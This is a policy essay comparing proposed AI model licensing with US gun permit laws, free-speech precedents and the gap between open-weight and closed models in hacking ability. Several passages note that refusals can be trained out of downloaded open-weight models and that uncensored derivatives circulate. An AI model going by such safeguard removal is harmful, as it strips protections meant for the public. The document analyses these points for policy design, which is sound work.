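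Other states' laws fit the same pattern. McCourt and colleagues found no consistent effect from background-check laws without permits in Maryland and Pennsylvania, and an earlier study found none when Indiana and Tennessee repealed theirs. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Permit laws were associated with an 18.3% lower rate of gun homicides, but background checks alone were not associated with a reduction.

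Siegel's study is valuable partly because so much of the other research has overlapping authors. Webster and Vernick worked on the Connecticut study, the first Missouri study, the reanalysis of both and the California study. They published the disappointing California result, which counts in their favor, but the four papers are not four independent confirmations. Given Siegel's estimate and the estimates of 28% in Connecticut and roughly 25% in Missouri, a permit law might plausibly reduce gun homicides by a fifth or a quarter, and the original estimate of 40% looks too high.

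### RAND's rating

The research organization RAND has spent a decade reviewing studies of American gun laws. The fifth and final scheduled edition of the review covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND (2026) said it had "increased confidence" that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce both gun homicides and total homicides.

According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), RAND finds only "limited" evidence for these effects, on a scale of "inconclusive", "limited", "moderate" and "supportive". RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) uses "limited" to mean that at least one sound study found a significant effect and no study of equal or better quality contradicted it. RAND also finds limited evidence that permits reduce mass shootings. Before the fourth edition, it had either no usable evidence or only inconclusive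 evidence on that question (The Trace, 2024).

RAND rates the evidence for background checks higher than the evidence for permit laws. It finds "moderate" evidence that checks by licensed dealers reduce gun homicides, and that extending checks to private sales reduces homicides overall. The ratings measure how much good research supports an effect, not how large the effect is, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the studies of California and other states. Many more states have changed their background-check laws than their permit laws, which gives researchers more changes to study. A small effect found in several good studies can rate higher than a large one based on evidence from Connecticut and Missouri.

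County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* cites many of the same papers as RAND but says there is "strong evidence" that such laws reduce gun homicides and suicides. RAND's caution seems more appropriate while so few states have changed their laws.

### Why the evidence is still thin

*Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide*, a 2025 study covering three decades, examined only four changes in state law. Connecticut and Maryland adopted permit requirements, Missouri repealed its requirement, and Michigan repealed part of its law. Missouri's repeal was associated with a 27.6% rise in gun killings by intimate partners. The rise was clear among Black victims, but there was no significant change among white victims.

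More states would help, but only up to a point. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* points out that there are only 50 states and that homicides are statistically rare, so even a real effect is easy to miss. States also choose when to change their laws. A legislature may pass a permit law because homicides have just risen sharply, and some of that increase might have reversed without the law.

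Permits also don't control every way of getting a gun. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 28% to 43% of guns come from sources other than licensed dealers. The share is higher among criminals. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues cite a study of offenders in states with loose gun laws, in which about 80% of those who got a gun for a crime had used a private source. Permit laws like Connecticut's legally cover private sales, but a thief or street dealer won't check for a permit. Criminals who want automatic fire can now get around the 1934 act by fitting an illegal part to an ordinary pistol.

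Missouri gives some idea of how much this substitution matters. After the state repealed its permit law, a larger share of the guns police recovered from crimes had been sold in Missouri. This suggests that some criminals had been getting their guns from other states while the law was in force. But if everyone the law stopped had done that, its repeal should not have raised the number of killings, so the law evidently kept some people from getting guns.

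Researchers know much less about how permits burden the people who obey them. A law-abiding buyer in Connecticut has to spend a day in training and then wait, and someone who is being threatened may need a gun sooner. RAND's review found large gaps in the research on defensive gun use, so nobody can say with much confidence how often a delay leaves someone unable to protect themselves. Still, 75% of gun owners in states with handgun licensing approved of it in surveys between 2013 and 2019, according to Webster's slides.

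## How well does the comparison with firearms fit AI?

Most people who compare AI with guns do so to argue against regulation. *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, published in Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter after Fable's return, warns that normalizing government control of AI models would be "more destructive to freedom than any gun control law". It interprets the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, as a bet that dangerous technology does less harm when many people hold it than when a few do. It calls for similar rights to create, buy and own AI models, and says Anthropic and OpenAI should have sued.

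*AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* presents AI as an equalizer, arguing that someone whose opponent has a powerful model needs one too, much as a defendant needs a lawyer to face a prosecutor. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* attacks a plan from the campaign group ControlAI to ban superintelligence and license advanced AI development, calling it failed "anti-gun logic". The article concedes that such a plan might work for a while, because a data center is about as hard to hide as an illegal gun factory. It argues that the plan will fail once people can do the same research at home.

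Critics of open access also use the comparison with guns. In July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, replied in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that this was like giving 8.3 billion people "very big guns" and hoping the good people would win. Wroe wants "responsible, judicious regulation" but doesn't ask for gun-style permits.

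Supporters of AI permits seem to prefer comparisons other than firearms. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants an approval system like the one for medicines. The former labor secretary Robert Reich points to nuclear weapons and pathogens. They may avoid the firearms comparison for tactical reasons, since gun licensing divides Americans and hardly anyone defends unlicensed nuclear weapons. But avoiding it leaves out useful evidence, because researchers have compared killings under laws that do and don't require gun permits.

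### Copies and mistakes

If a straw buyer fools the police, one more criminal gets one gun, so a permit law can fail fairly often and still reduce killings. By contrast, one approved person who posts a model's weights online makes them available to everyone. A permit system for holding weights therefore has to work almost every time, which is hard for any permit system to achieve. Hosted access is more like a gun sale, because a wrongly approved account helps one attacker until the developer closes it.

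The scale of the harm matters in a similar way. Suppose ten people want to do harm, and a permit system has an 80% chance of stopping each of them. If each would have shot and killed one person, the system saves eight lives on average. If each could instead start a pandemic, the chance that at least one gets through is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming the outcomes are independent. Hacking falls in between, since most attacks are separate crimes but one attacker can hit many hospitals at once. The case for a permit system is therefore stronger when the possible harm is larger, though the system is also less adequate on its own.

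### A tool with many uses

British police can ask a rifle buyer what the rifle is for and get a short answer, but most Fable users would struggle to say so briefly what they use Fable for. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), groups models with web browsers, calculators and word processors, whose makers can't guarantee that nobody will use them for harm. Howard would regulate high-risk applications, such as those in healthcare, rather than model development.

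Most people do use a model much as they would a calculator, but a calculator can't find a flaw in a hospital's billing system. A permit should therefore cover only the dangerous ability. Requiring one for all of Fable would burden millions of people who are fixing their own code or drafting letters, while requiring one for writing exploits would burden mainly security professionals. Anthropic already makes roughly this distinction. Gun sellers can't restrict only the dangerous uses of an ordinary rifle, because it fires at whatever its owner aims at.

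Verfassungsblog's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026) argues for guns constrained by AI. It begins with the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which the shooter had planned with help from ChatGPT. OpenAI now faces a civil lawsuit because its systems failed to flag the shooter's account to the authorities. A gun dealer could hardly face the same complaint, since dealers don't hear their customers' private conversations.

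Monitoring makes a permit more workable, because the developer can correct a bad approval after seeing how the person behaves. It also makes the permit somewhat less necessary, because a developer that can spot an attack early relies less on screening people in advance. But monitoring comes too late when a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

### Taking access back

Revoking a gun license doesn't remove the gun. In the 1990s Congress passed two laws that barred people from having firearms if they were under a domestic violence protection order or had been convicted of domestic violence. *Domestic Violence, Firearms, and a Federal Registry* (Carlson, 2023) argues that poor enforcement has weakened both laws, largely because there is no national registry of gun owners.

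Access to a hosted model is easier to take away than a gun, since the developer can end it in seconds. Downloaded weights are harder to take away, because police who seize a rifle know its owner no longer has it, while a seized laptop may not hold the only copy of the model.

### The 1986 ban on a gun registry

The registry that Carlson notes is missing is absent because Congress chose to prohibit it. In 1986 Congress barred the government from issuing rules that create "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions" (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). This is one of four provisions that together rule out a national registry of most modern guns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2022). The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm explains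 the worry behind them, which is that registries "facilitate firearm confiscation" (NRA-ILA, 2021).

Police can still trace a gun by starting with its serial number and following the sales records to a buyer. Dealers keep those records until they go out of business, and then ATF takes them. Schlangen (2026), in *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete*, reports that ATF held nearly 921 million such records by November 2021 and had digitized 94% of them. ATF's director said in 2024 that the agency pays to have the search function removed from its copy of Adobe Acrobat so that the files don't become a registry.

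Schlangen worries that AI could make this precaution pointless. A model that combined sales records with background-check patterns and other federal data might identify probable gun owners even though nobody had built a registry. Schlangen doesn't claim that ATF does this. The argument also has a legal weakness, because the 1986 provision limits what rules the government may issue, and an agency might not need a new rule to run a model on files it already has. However, a separate 2011 law forbids ATF from spending money to retrieve closed dealers' records by name.

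The paper is about gun records and takes no position on licensing AI, but the three uses of a registry it distinguishes are also useful for thinking about AI permits. Officials can look up one person, list all the probable owners in an area, or trace a weapon to its owner. A developer's logs could support all three kinds of search on its users, and would also show what those users asked. A compromise based on the gun rules would leave the records with the developer and let investigators trace a crime to a user, but not compile lists of users. The 1986 ban covers only guns, so Congress would have to write that limit into an AI law.

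Tracing would still be harder in one respect, because an attack program has no serial number. Investigators who found one on the hospital's server might have to ask every major developer to search its logs. They would also have less time than investigators tracing a gun. In 2026 ATF was considering whether dealers should keep sales records for 20 or 30 years, according to *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, while Anthropic deletes most of its logs from Fable and Mythos after 30 days. A hospital that noticed a break-in two months later might find the logs already deleted. Keeping logs longer would help the police, but it would also bring the developer closer to holding the kind of registry gun owners fear.

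### What defenders lose

A gun can stop one attacker, but when a model finds a flaw in billing software, its maker can fix the flaw for every hospital that installs the patch. Refusing a model to a competent defender can therefore leave many other people worse off, which is a reason to issue permits quickly and approve defenders generously.

The equalizer argument is also most persuasive here, but it leaves out timing. Wroe and Bassi argue in *Running amok* that a rapid flood of weapons favors attackers. That seems right for software, at least at first, because a hospital may need weeks to install a patch, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw during that time.

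Restricting a new model for a short time can give defenders a head start. Rosenquist, in *Mythos Frontier AI Model Restrictions are Lifted*, thought that OpenAI and Chinese companies were only weeks behind Mythos, and suggested an "N-1" rule that would single out the latest models. Gun licensing has no equivalent, since a few weeks' notice doesn't protect people from being shot. But defenders have to use the time to patch their systems, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money and attention from patching and concentrate power in a few companies and agencies.

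### Kit guns and removable safeguards

Guns assembled from kits may be a closer parallel to open-weight models. Some kit sellers argued that a box of parts isn't a firearm, so they didn't need a federal license. These sellers ran no background checks and stamped no serial numbers. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, but the traces almost always failed.

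In 2022 ATF issued a rule that brought many gun kits under the Gun Control Act of 1968, which covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. Gun makers and hobbyists sued, arguing that this wording could never include a kit. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, used a kit named "Buy Build Shoot" as his example. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. The act expressly counts starter guns as weapons, and an amateur can convert one in under an hour. Gorsuch reasoned that a kit needing no more time or skill must count as well. He added that people often name unfinished things by their purpose, as when a friend calls an unassembled purchase from IKEA a "table".

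A developer might release an open-weight model that refuses to write attack programs and describe it as harmless. Anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) describes many uncensored models, often derived from open-source ones, that will answer almost anything and are easy to find on popular platforms.

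A "readily converted" test would be a sensible response. Officials would judge the model by what it can do after a reasonable effort to remove its safeguards. ATF's rule considers the time, ease, skill and equipment a conversion takes, and whether the missing parts are available, all of which have counterparts in AI. If a competent engineer with a rented server can remove the model's refusals in an afternoon, the regulator should treat them as absent. If the model never learned to hack, and teaching it would take a large team several months, it is more like the raw castings and unmachined blocks that ATF's rule excludes.

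The test would need two changes. Every buyer of a kit has to do the 21 minutes of work, but one person can strip a model's safeguards and post the result so that nobody else has to. For a model, the regulator should therefore ask how hard the job would be for a skilled person who wanted to share the result, rather than for a novice.

The second problem is purpose. Gorsuch wrote that the act covers only instruments of combat, not industrial tools that happen to fire a projectile. The purpose of the "Buy Build Shoot" kit was obvious. A general-purpose model is more like the industrial tool, and few people would call it an unfinished weapon just because retraining could make it write ransomware. An AI law based on the conversion test would have to specify the dangerous abilities and apply regardless of what the developer meant the model for.

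The ruling also leaves the boundary vague. The Court decided only that the act covers some kits, and Gorsuch compared the question of which others it covers to asking when a heap of sand that loses its grains one by one stops being a heap. AI bills already have this problem. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Schlangen complains that the Ban Superintelligence Act would cover AI already in use, which the sponsors themselves say has the traits they want to ban.

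The case does not allow agencies to stretch old laws freely to fit new products. A year earlier the Court had struck down another ATF rule, on devices called bump stocks, because the rule went beyond the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concludes from the two cases that the exact words of the statute decide such disputes. ATF won on kits because Congress had written a broad definition in 1968. An agency that wants to regulate models with removable safeguards would be much less likely to lose in court if Congress wrote a similarly broad definition for them.

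### Pathogens, medicines and pilots

Reich (2026) writes that "we don't allow corporations" to come up with new nuclear weapons or pathogens, and asks why AI should be different. For existing pathogens, at least, the American system relies less on prohibition than this suggests. Laboratories can hold many dangerous germs if they register and accept inspections under the Federal Select Agent Program.

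The rules for institutions that hold dangerous germs fit model weights better than gun licensing does. A thief can grow a stolen sample into as much of the germ as they want, so the rules have to prevent the first loss. They can be strict because few institutions need the germs, and few need the weights of a frontier model either. Inspecting millions of hosted users this way would be absurd, but it makes more sense for the small number who want help with dangerous biology. OpenAI's biology program, which accepts only institutions with internal controls, is already a bit like this.

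Controlled medicines are a better guide to hosted access than firearms are. The government approves the drug, doctors register before they prescribe it, and the patient needs a prescription. Federal law sorts these drugs into schedules, with tighter rules for the more dangerous ones. A similar schedule for AI might leave debugging open to everyone, require an identity check to confirm known flaws, and limit writing exploits to people with an approved employer. The comparison is weaker for government approval, the part Hinton wants, because a general-purpose model has no fixed task to test it on.

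A pilot's license, like the proposed AI driver's license, mainly certifies skill and does little to stop people who intend harm. It works partly because pilots who fly unsafely endanger themselves, whereas someone who attacks a hospital's computers may be on another continent.

A further problem with the driver's license proposal, *The AI Driver's Licence*, is that it would require a license for systems in the "high risk" category of the EU's AI Act, which depends largely on what a system is used for. A recruiter who uses software to sort job applications could need a license, while someone using a general-purpose model to look for software flaws might not.

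### Typewriter permits in Romania

Governments have also licensed tools for writing. In 1983 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government required Romanians to get police permission to buy or keep a typewriter. Pessimists Archive's *Remember Typewriter Licenses?* lists the rules and recommends this history to people debating language models. Owners applied in writing and gave the police a sample of the machine's letters and numbers. They could not lend a typewriter for use outside their homes and had to report a lost or stolen one within 24 hours. If the police withdrew a license, the owner could appeal once and had ten days to sell the machine to a state shop. Breaking the rules could lead to confiscation and a fine of $240.

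The written rules resemble a fairly careful permit system, with an application, a duty to report losses, a ban on sharing and even an appeal, which is more than the trusted-access programs promise. But their apparent aim was to stop leaflets criticizing the government, and the police could refuse anyone who posed "a danger to public order or state security". The type samples would presumably have helped the police find out who had typed a leaflet.

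For someone drafting a letter or a pamphlet, a language model is much more like a typewriter than a gun. Requiring a permit for every capable model would let officials decide who may use an ordinary writing tool, and the developer's logs would contain the text itself, which reveals much more than a sample of a typewriter's type. A permit only for writing software exploits would affect few of the people Ceaușescu wanted to silence. Any law that licenses users should therefore apply to specific dangerous abilities and list narrow grounds for refusal, such as a conviction for hacking, that do not include public order.

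## Would licensing model releases violate free speech?

A typewriter permit like Romania's would be unlikely to survive in an American court. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government rule that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterward. The Supreme Court has never decided whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. Even so, courts would probably uphold a requirement to get a permit before publishing dangerous model weights, if it were narrow and decisions were fast, but probably not one that covered every use of a chatbot.

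Judges distrust permits to publish partly because nobody outside the licensing office sees what it refuses. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a case about permits for software, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit warned that under such permits people censor themselves and officials can hide abuses of their power.

An order blocking a particular publication is the hardest restraint to defend. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a trial judge did stop a magazine from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material.

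Courts apply a more lenient test to licensing schemes that have procedural safeguards. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the litigation risks of AI laws, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to apply this test to release permits and to allow well-designed ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the study, calls it a "starting point" outside its team's expertise on the page for *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025). The caution is fair, since the study misdescribes the encryption program in its main precedent as a tool for finding security flaws.

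### The encryption cases

That program was Snuffle, which Daniel Bernstein devised as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export license for the code, the paper and a set of instructions in English. Under later Commerce Department rules, posting encryption code online counted as an export if foreigners could reach it, although anyone could print the same code in a book without a license.

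Bernstein sued and won. The Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the rules gave "boundless discretion" to officials, who could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

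The ruling is weaker than its reputation suggests. It covered source code but did not decide whether object code, the form that computers run, is also protected. It also has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the dispute ended before they ruled.

A developer who persuades a judge that code is speech may still lose a challenge to licensing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, an Ohio law professor named Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said judges should also consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against distributing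 a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

### Are weights speech?

By this reasoning, the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model. Mark and Scher point out that engineers write training programs in readable languages and discuss them with each other. However, Mark and Scher think a company's commercial code might get less protection than a student's project.

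The encryption cases apply less clearly to model weights. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly tell a machine what to do. They are billions of numbers, which even a skilled engineer can't read the way she could read Snuffle's source code. Mark and Scher agree that weights are more like object code, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against protecting them as speech.

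Some civil-liberties groups have objected to restrictions on open models on free-speech grounds. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the Commerce Department warning that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Abundance Institute argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the same department that the First Amendment limits the department's power over both publishing and using open models.

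The point about science has some force, because researchers do exchange weights to study how models work, and papers about a model's internals are hard to check without them. But many objects teach people something. Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr's observation that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand somebody the lock. If that made the padlock speech, almost everything would be speech. The argument against protecting weights as speech seems stronger overall, but not by enough for Congress to rely on it.

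### Answers and hosted access

A model's answers have a stronger claim to protection, since they are mostly words. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that they are protected because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. The right to receive information is well established. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it.

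Salib (2024) argues that the output of generative AI is nobody's protected speech. He worries that protecting it would endanger the safety laws most likely to prevent a catastrophe. Mark and Scher take a middle position, that a model has no speech rights of its own but a person who uses one to write is still speaking. This seems the most workable view. Someone who drafts a pamphlet with Fable has as good a claim to protection as someone who types it herself, and a judge could accept that without deciding what Fable is.

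Rozenshtein compares hosted access to a video game, arguing that the government couldn't ban a game's sale just because its object code isn't speech, since players would lose the expression it contains. A law that stopped people from using hosted models would likewise take away a tool they write with and learn from. A law against publishing weights would interfere much less, because most people use models over the internet and never need to download them.

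The government therefore probably has more constitutional room to control weights than to control hosted models. This is convenient for a safety regulator because weights, unlike hosted models, can't be recalled after release. But this extra room depends on hosted access staying open. If a model were available only as a download, the government would also be deciding who could use it when it licensed the weights.

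### Does the rule target function or content?

Supporters of regulation reply to the civil-liberties groups that a safety law regulates what a model does, regardless of what it expresses. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes AI systems as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech itself. It accepts that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. Lawfare has also published the opposing view that a language model is itself pure speech, in which case courts would apply their strictest test to a permit requirement.

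The outcome could depend on which test the court applies. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. A law that doesn't depend on the content of speech only has to serve an important interest, and it can be less narrowly tailored.

The argument from function is fairly good for hacking. An attack program breaks into a hospital's billing system whether or not anybody reads it, so a permit requirement triggered by a model's ability to write working attacks mostly regulates what machines do. The argument is weaker for biology, because instructions for growing a pathogen do harm only when a person reads and follows them. A rule against a model that gives such instructions looks a lot like a rule about content. A permit requirement for models with dangerous biological abilities might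 therefore be harder to defend than one for hacking, even though a pandemic could be far worse than a break-in.

Mark and Scher think a biology rule could pass even the strict test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations. The government didn't have to show that an attack was imminent. The precedent supports their view, but it concerned help given directly to known terrorists, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently about the same subjects. Someone who posts model weights publicly isn't working with anyone in particular.

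Another objection is that existing law is enough. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) advised them to avoid AI-specific rules and use existing law on matters such as fraud and defamation. That advice is sensible for most harms but less helpful for released weights, because a court that punishes the publisher can't retrieve the copies.

The debate resumed after the June shutdown, when the lawyer Preston Byrne argued that models are speech. *The Once and Future Fable 5* replied that governments regulate many activities just as speech-like. Doctors and lawyers, for instance, talk for much of their working day and still need licenses.

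### Files for printing guns

The closest precedent for publishing weights may be the litigation over Defense Distributed, a Texas company that posted files in 2013 for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed export. The company complied, then sued in 2015, claiming among other things that the government had violated its right to free speech.

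The trial judge refused to suspend the export rules while the case went on. In 2016 a divided appeals court upheld that refusal without deciding whether the rules violated the First Amendment. It reasoned mainly that files published during the case would stay online forever even if the company lost, whereas making the company wait would only delay publication if it won. Judge Edith Jones dissented, treating the files as speech.

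Mark and Scher count the trial judge's decision among those upholding limits on software, which slightly overstates it because it was only a preliminary ruling. But the argument about timing applies equally to model weights, and a judge deciding whether to let a developer publish during a lawsuit would probably find it persuasive.

The Trump administration settled with the company in 2018 and agreed to let it publish, but a group of states got a court to block the change. Responsibility for most of these files later moved to the Commerce Department, which requires a license to post ready-to-print files for certain gun parts online, even though published software is generally exempt. So the United States already requires a license to post one kind of computer file online, but no court has settled whether that requirement is constitutional. A gun file also has a much more obvious purpose than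 a general-purpose model.

### What *Freedman* requires

The main rules for a permit to speak come from a dispute over film censorship. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theater owner, refused to submit a French film to Maryland's censors before showing it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film was unobjectionable, and he was testing the law.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) reversed his conviction. The Court didn't forbid states to review films in advance, but it required three safeguards:

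- The censor has a short, fixed time to either issue a license or go to court.
- A court has to reach a final decision promptly, and until then any restraint may only preserve the status quo.
- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected.

Maryland's law had none of these safeguards. The censors had no deadline, and an exhibitor they refused had to sue and persuade the judge. In the one case with a reported timeline, the first ruling took four months and the final victory took six. Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before the case even reached a judge.

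A permit for weights might not need all the safeguards *Freedman* requires. If weights aren't speech, *Freedman* doesn't apply. Mark and Scher note that the Court has also excused permit systems that don't depend on content, such as those for rallies in a park, from these safeguards, though such systems still need clear standards.

If a court applied *Freedman* to hosted access, Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June order would be hard to defend, because *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government and one of the rules he cited carries a presumption of denial.

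### A permit for weights, repaired

Suppose Congress drafts a law creating an office to license the publication of powerful models' weights. A court that treated weights as speech would probably object to all five clauses of the first draft.

| First draft | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need a license to publish weights, training code or research papers | Code and papers are probably speech | Cover only weights |
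| The office grants a license if publication is "in the national interest" | Officials can refuse anyone | List the dangerous abilities and how to test for them |
| The office has 90 days and can refer hard cases to the president | Slow, with no final deadline | Give it 30 days to issue a license or sue |
| The developer must prove that the model is safe | The burden is on the speaker | The developer supplies the model and test results, and the office proves the danger |
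| Only the office can reconsider a refusal | No judge is involved | A judge rules within 21 days |

The office gives up little by making the first repair, since a research paper can't hack a hospital. The repair also avoids the problem that concerned the trial judge in Bernstein's case, who found that the encryption rules restrained scholars from teaching, publishing and speaking at conferences, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*.

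Safety advocates will like least the repair that puts the burden of proof on the office. Mark and Scher themselves want developers to demonstrate safety before release, as drug companies do. When tests are inconclusive, as they often will be for new abilities, the first draft would keep the weights private, while the repaired version would let the developer publish them. Congress could make the burden manageable by choosing carefully what the office has to prove. The office can test whether a model can write working attacks on hospital software, but proving that somebody will use it to kill people is nearly impossible.

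It is also uncertain whether 30 days is short enough. Testing a frontier model properly takes weeks, while a censor can watch a film in two hours, so a judge might allow more time for a model than for a film. But the office would take a legal risk by keeping the draft's 90 days and open-ended referral, because they closely match the encryption rules that the Ninth Circuit rejected.

The table leaves out appeals. If the judge rules for the developer on day 51 and the weights go online that evening, the government can still appeal, but winning would not make the weights private again. The law should keep the weights private for perhaps ten more days so that a higher court can decide whether to extend the wait. The appeals court's reasoning about gun files supports a short pause like this.

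Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises against skipping these repairs on the assumption that weights aren't speech. He considers their status unclear and wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections regardless. Mark and Scher give lawmakers similar advice. With these safeguards, an understaffed office would sometimes miss its deadline and have to allow the release of a dangerous model. But losing the whole law in court would be worse, and critics of the June order also wanted published standards and a prompt hearing.

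Even the repaired permit could apply to someone like Bernstein. A doctoral student can't afford to train a frontier model, but she can modify an open one and post the result. If every modified copy needed a license, thousands of students would have to apply. The conversion test from gun law would help, because the licensing office would judge the original model by what it could do with its safeguards removed. A student who removed them would add no danger that the office hadn't already considered, so she could publish without a license of her own. She would need one only if she had taught the model one of the listed abilities.

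## Can licensing work when similar models can be downloaded?

An American permit requirement for publishing weights would not bind Chinese companies, which make the strongest open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, including a gang that wants to attack a hospital. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing computers.

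The objection is that a permit on one model prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang attacks 100 hospitals. It would break into 5 without AI, 24 with the best model it can download, and 30 with a restricted model. The restricted model leads to 25 more break-ins than no AI, but a permit that keeps the gang from using it prevents only 6, because the gang would use the downloadable model instead. If the downloadable model were just as good, the permit would prevent none. That seems to have been the case for the simple flaws in Amazon's June report, since an open-weight Kimi model could find them too.

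### How far behind are open models?

Open models trail closed ones by a few months on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open release with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a combined index. On December 3, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

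A restriction on Fable 5.1 would have delayed attackers by 64 days, because Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The figure of 93 days overstates the delay because the count rises every day until the next open release. But developers may have had equally good private models earlier, as Raschka notes, and a restriction that began then would have delayed attackers for longer.

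Other estimates are longer. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, lists an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Open models may therefore be less capable than they appear on public tests.

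The gap in hacking ability matters more here, and it is somewhat wider. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

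In October, Lee and Barry reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.3, the next version, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 148 days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, though neither completed AISI's hardest one. Five months therefore seems like a reasonable working figure for how far open-weight models trail in hacking.

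### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The wait might have been worth less if Moonshot had released the best hacking model it could. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training on top. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from that training so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

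| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

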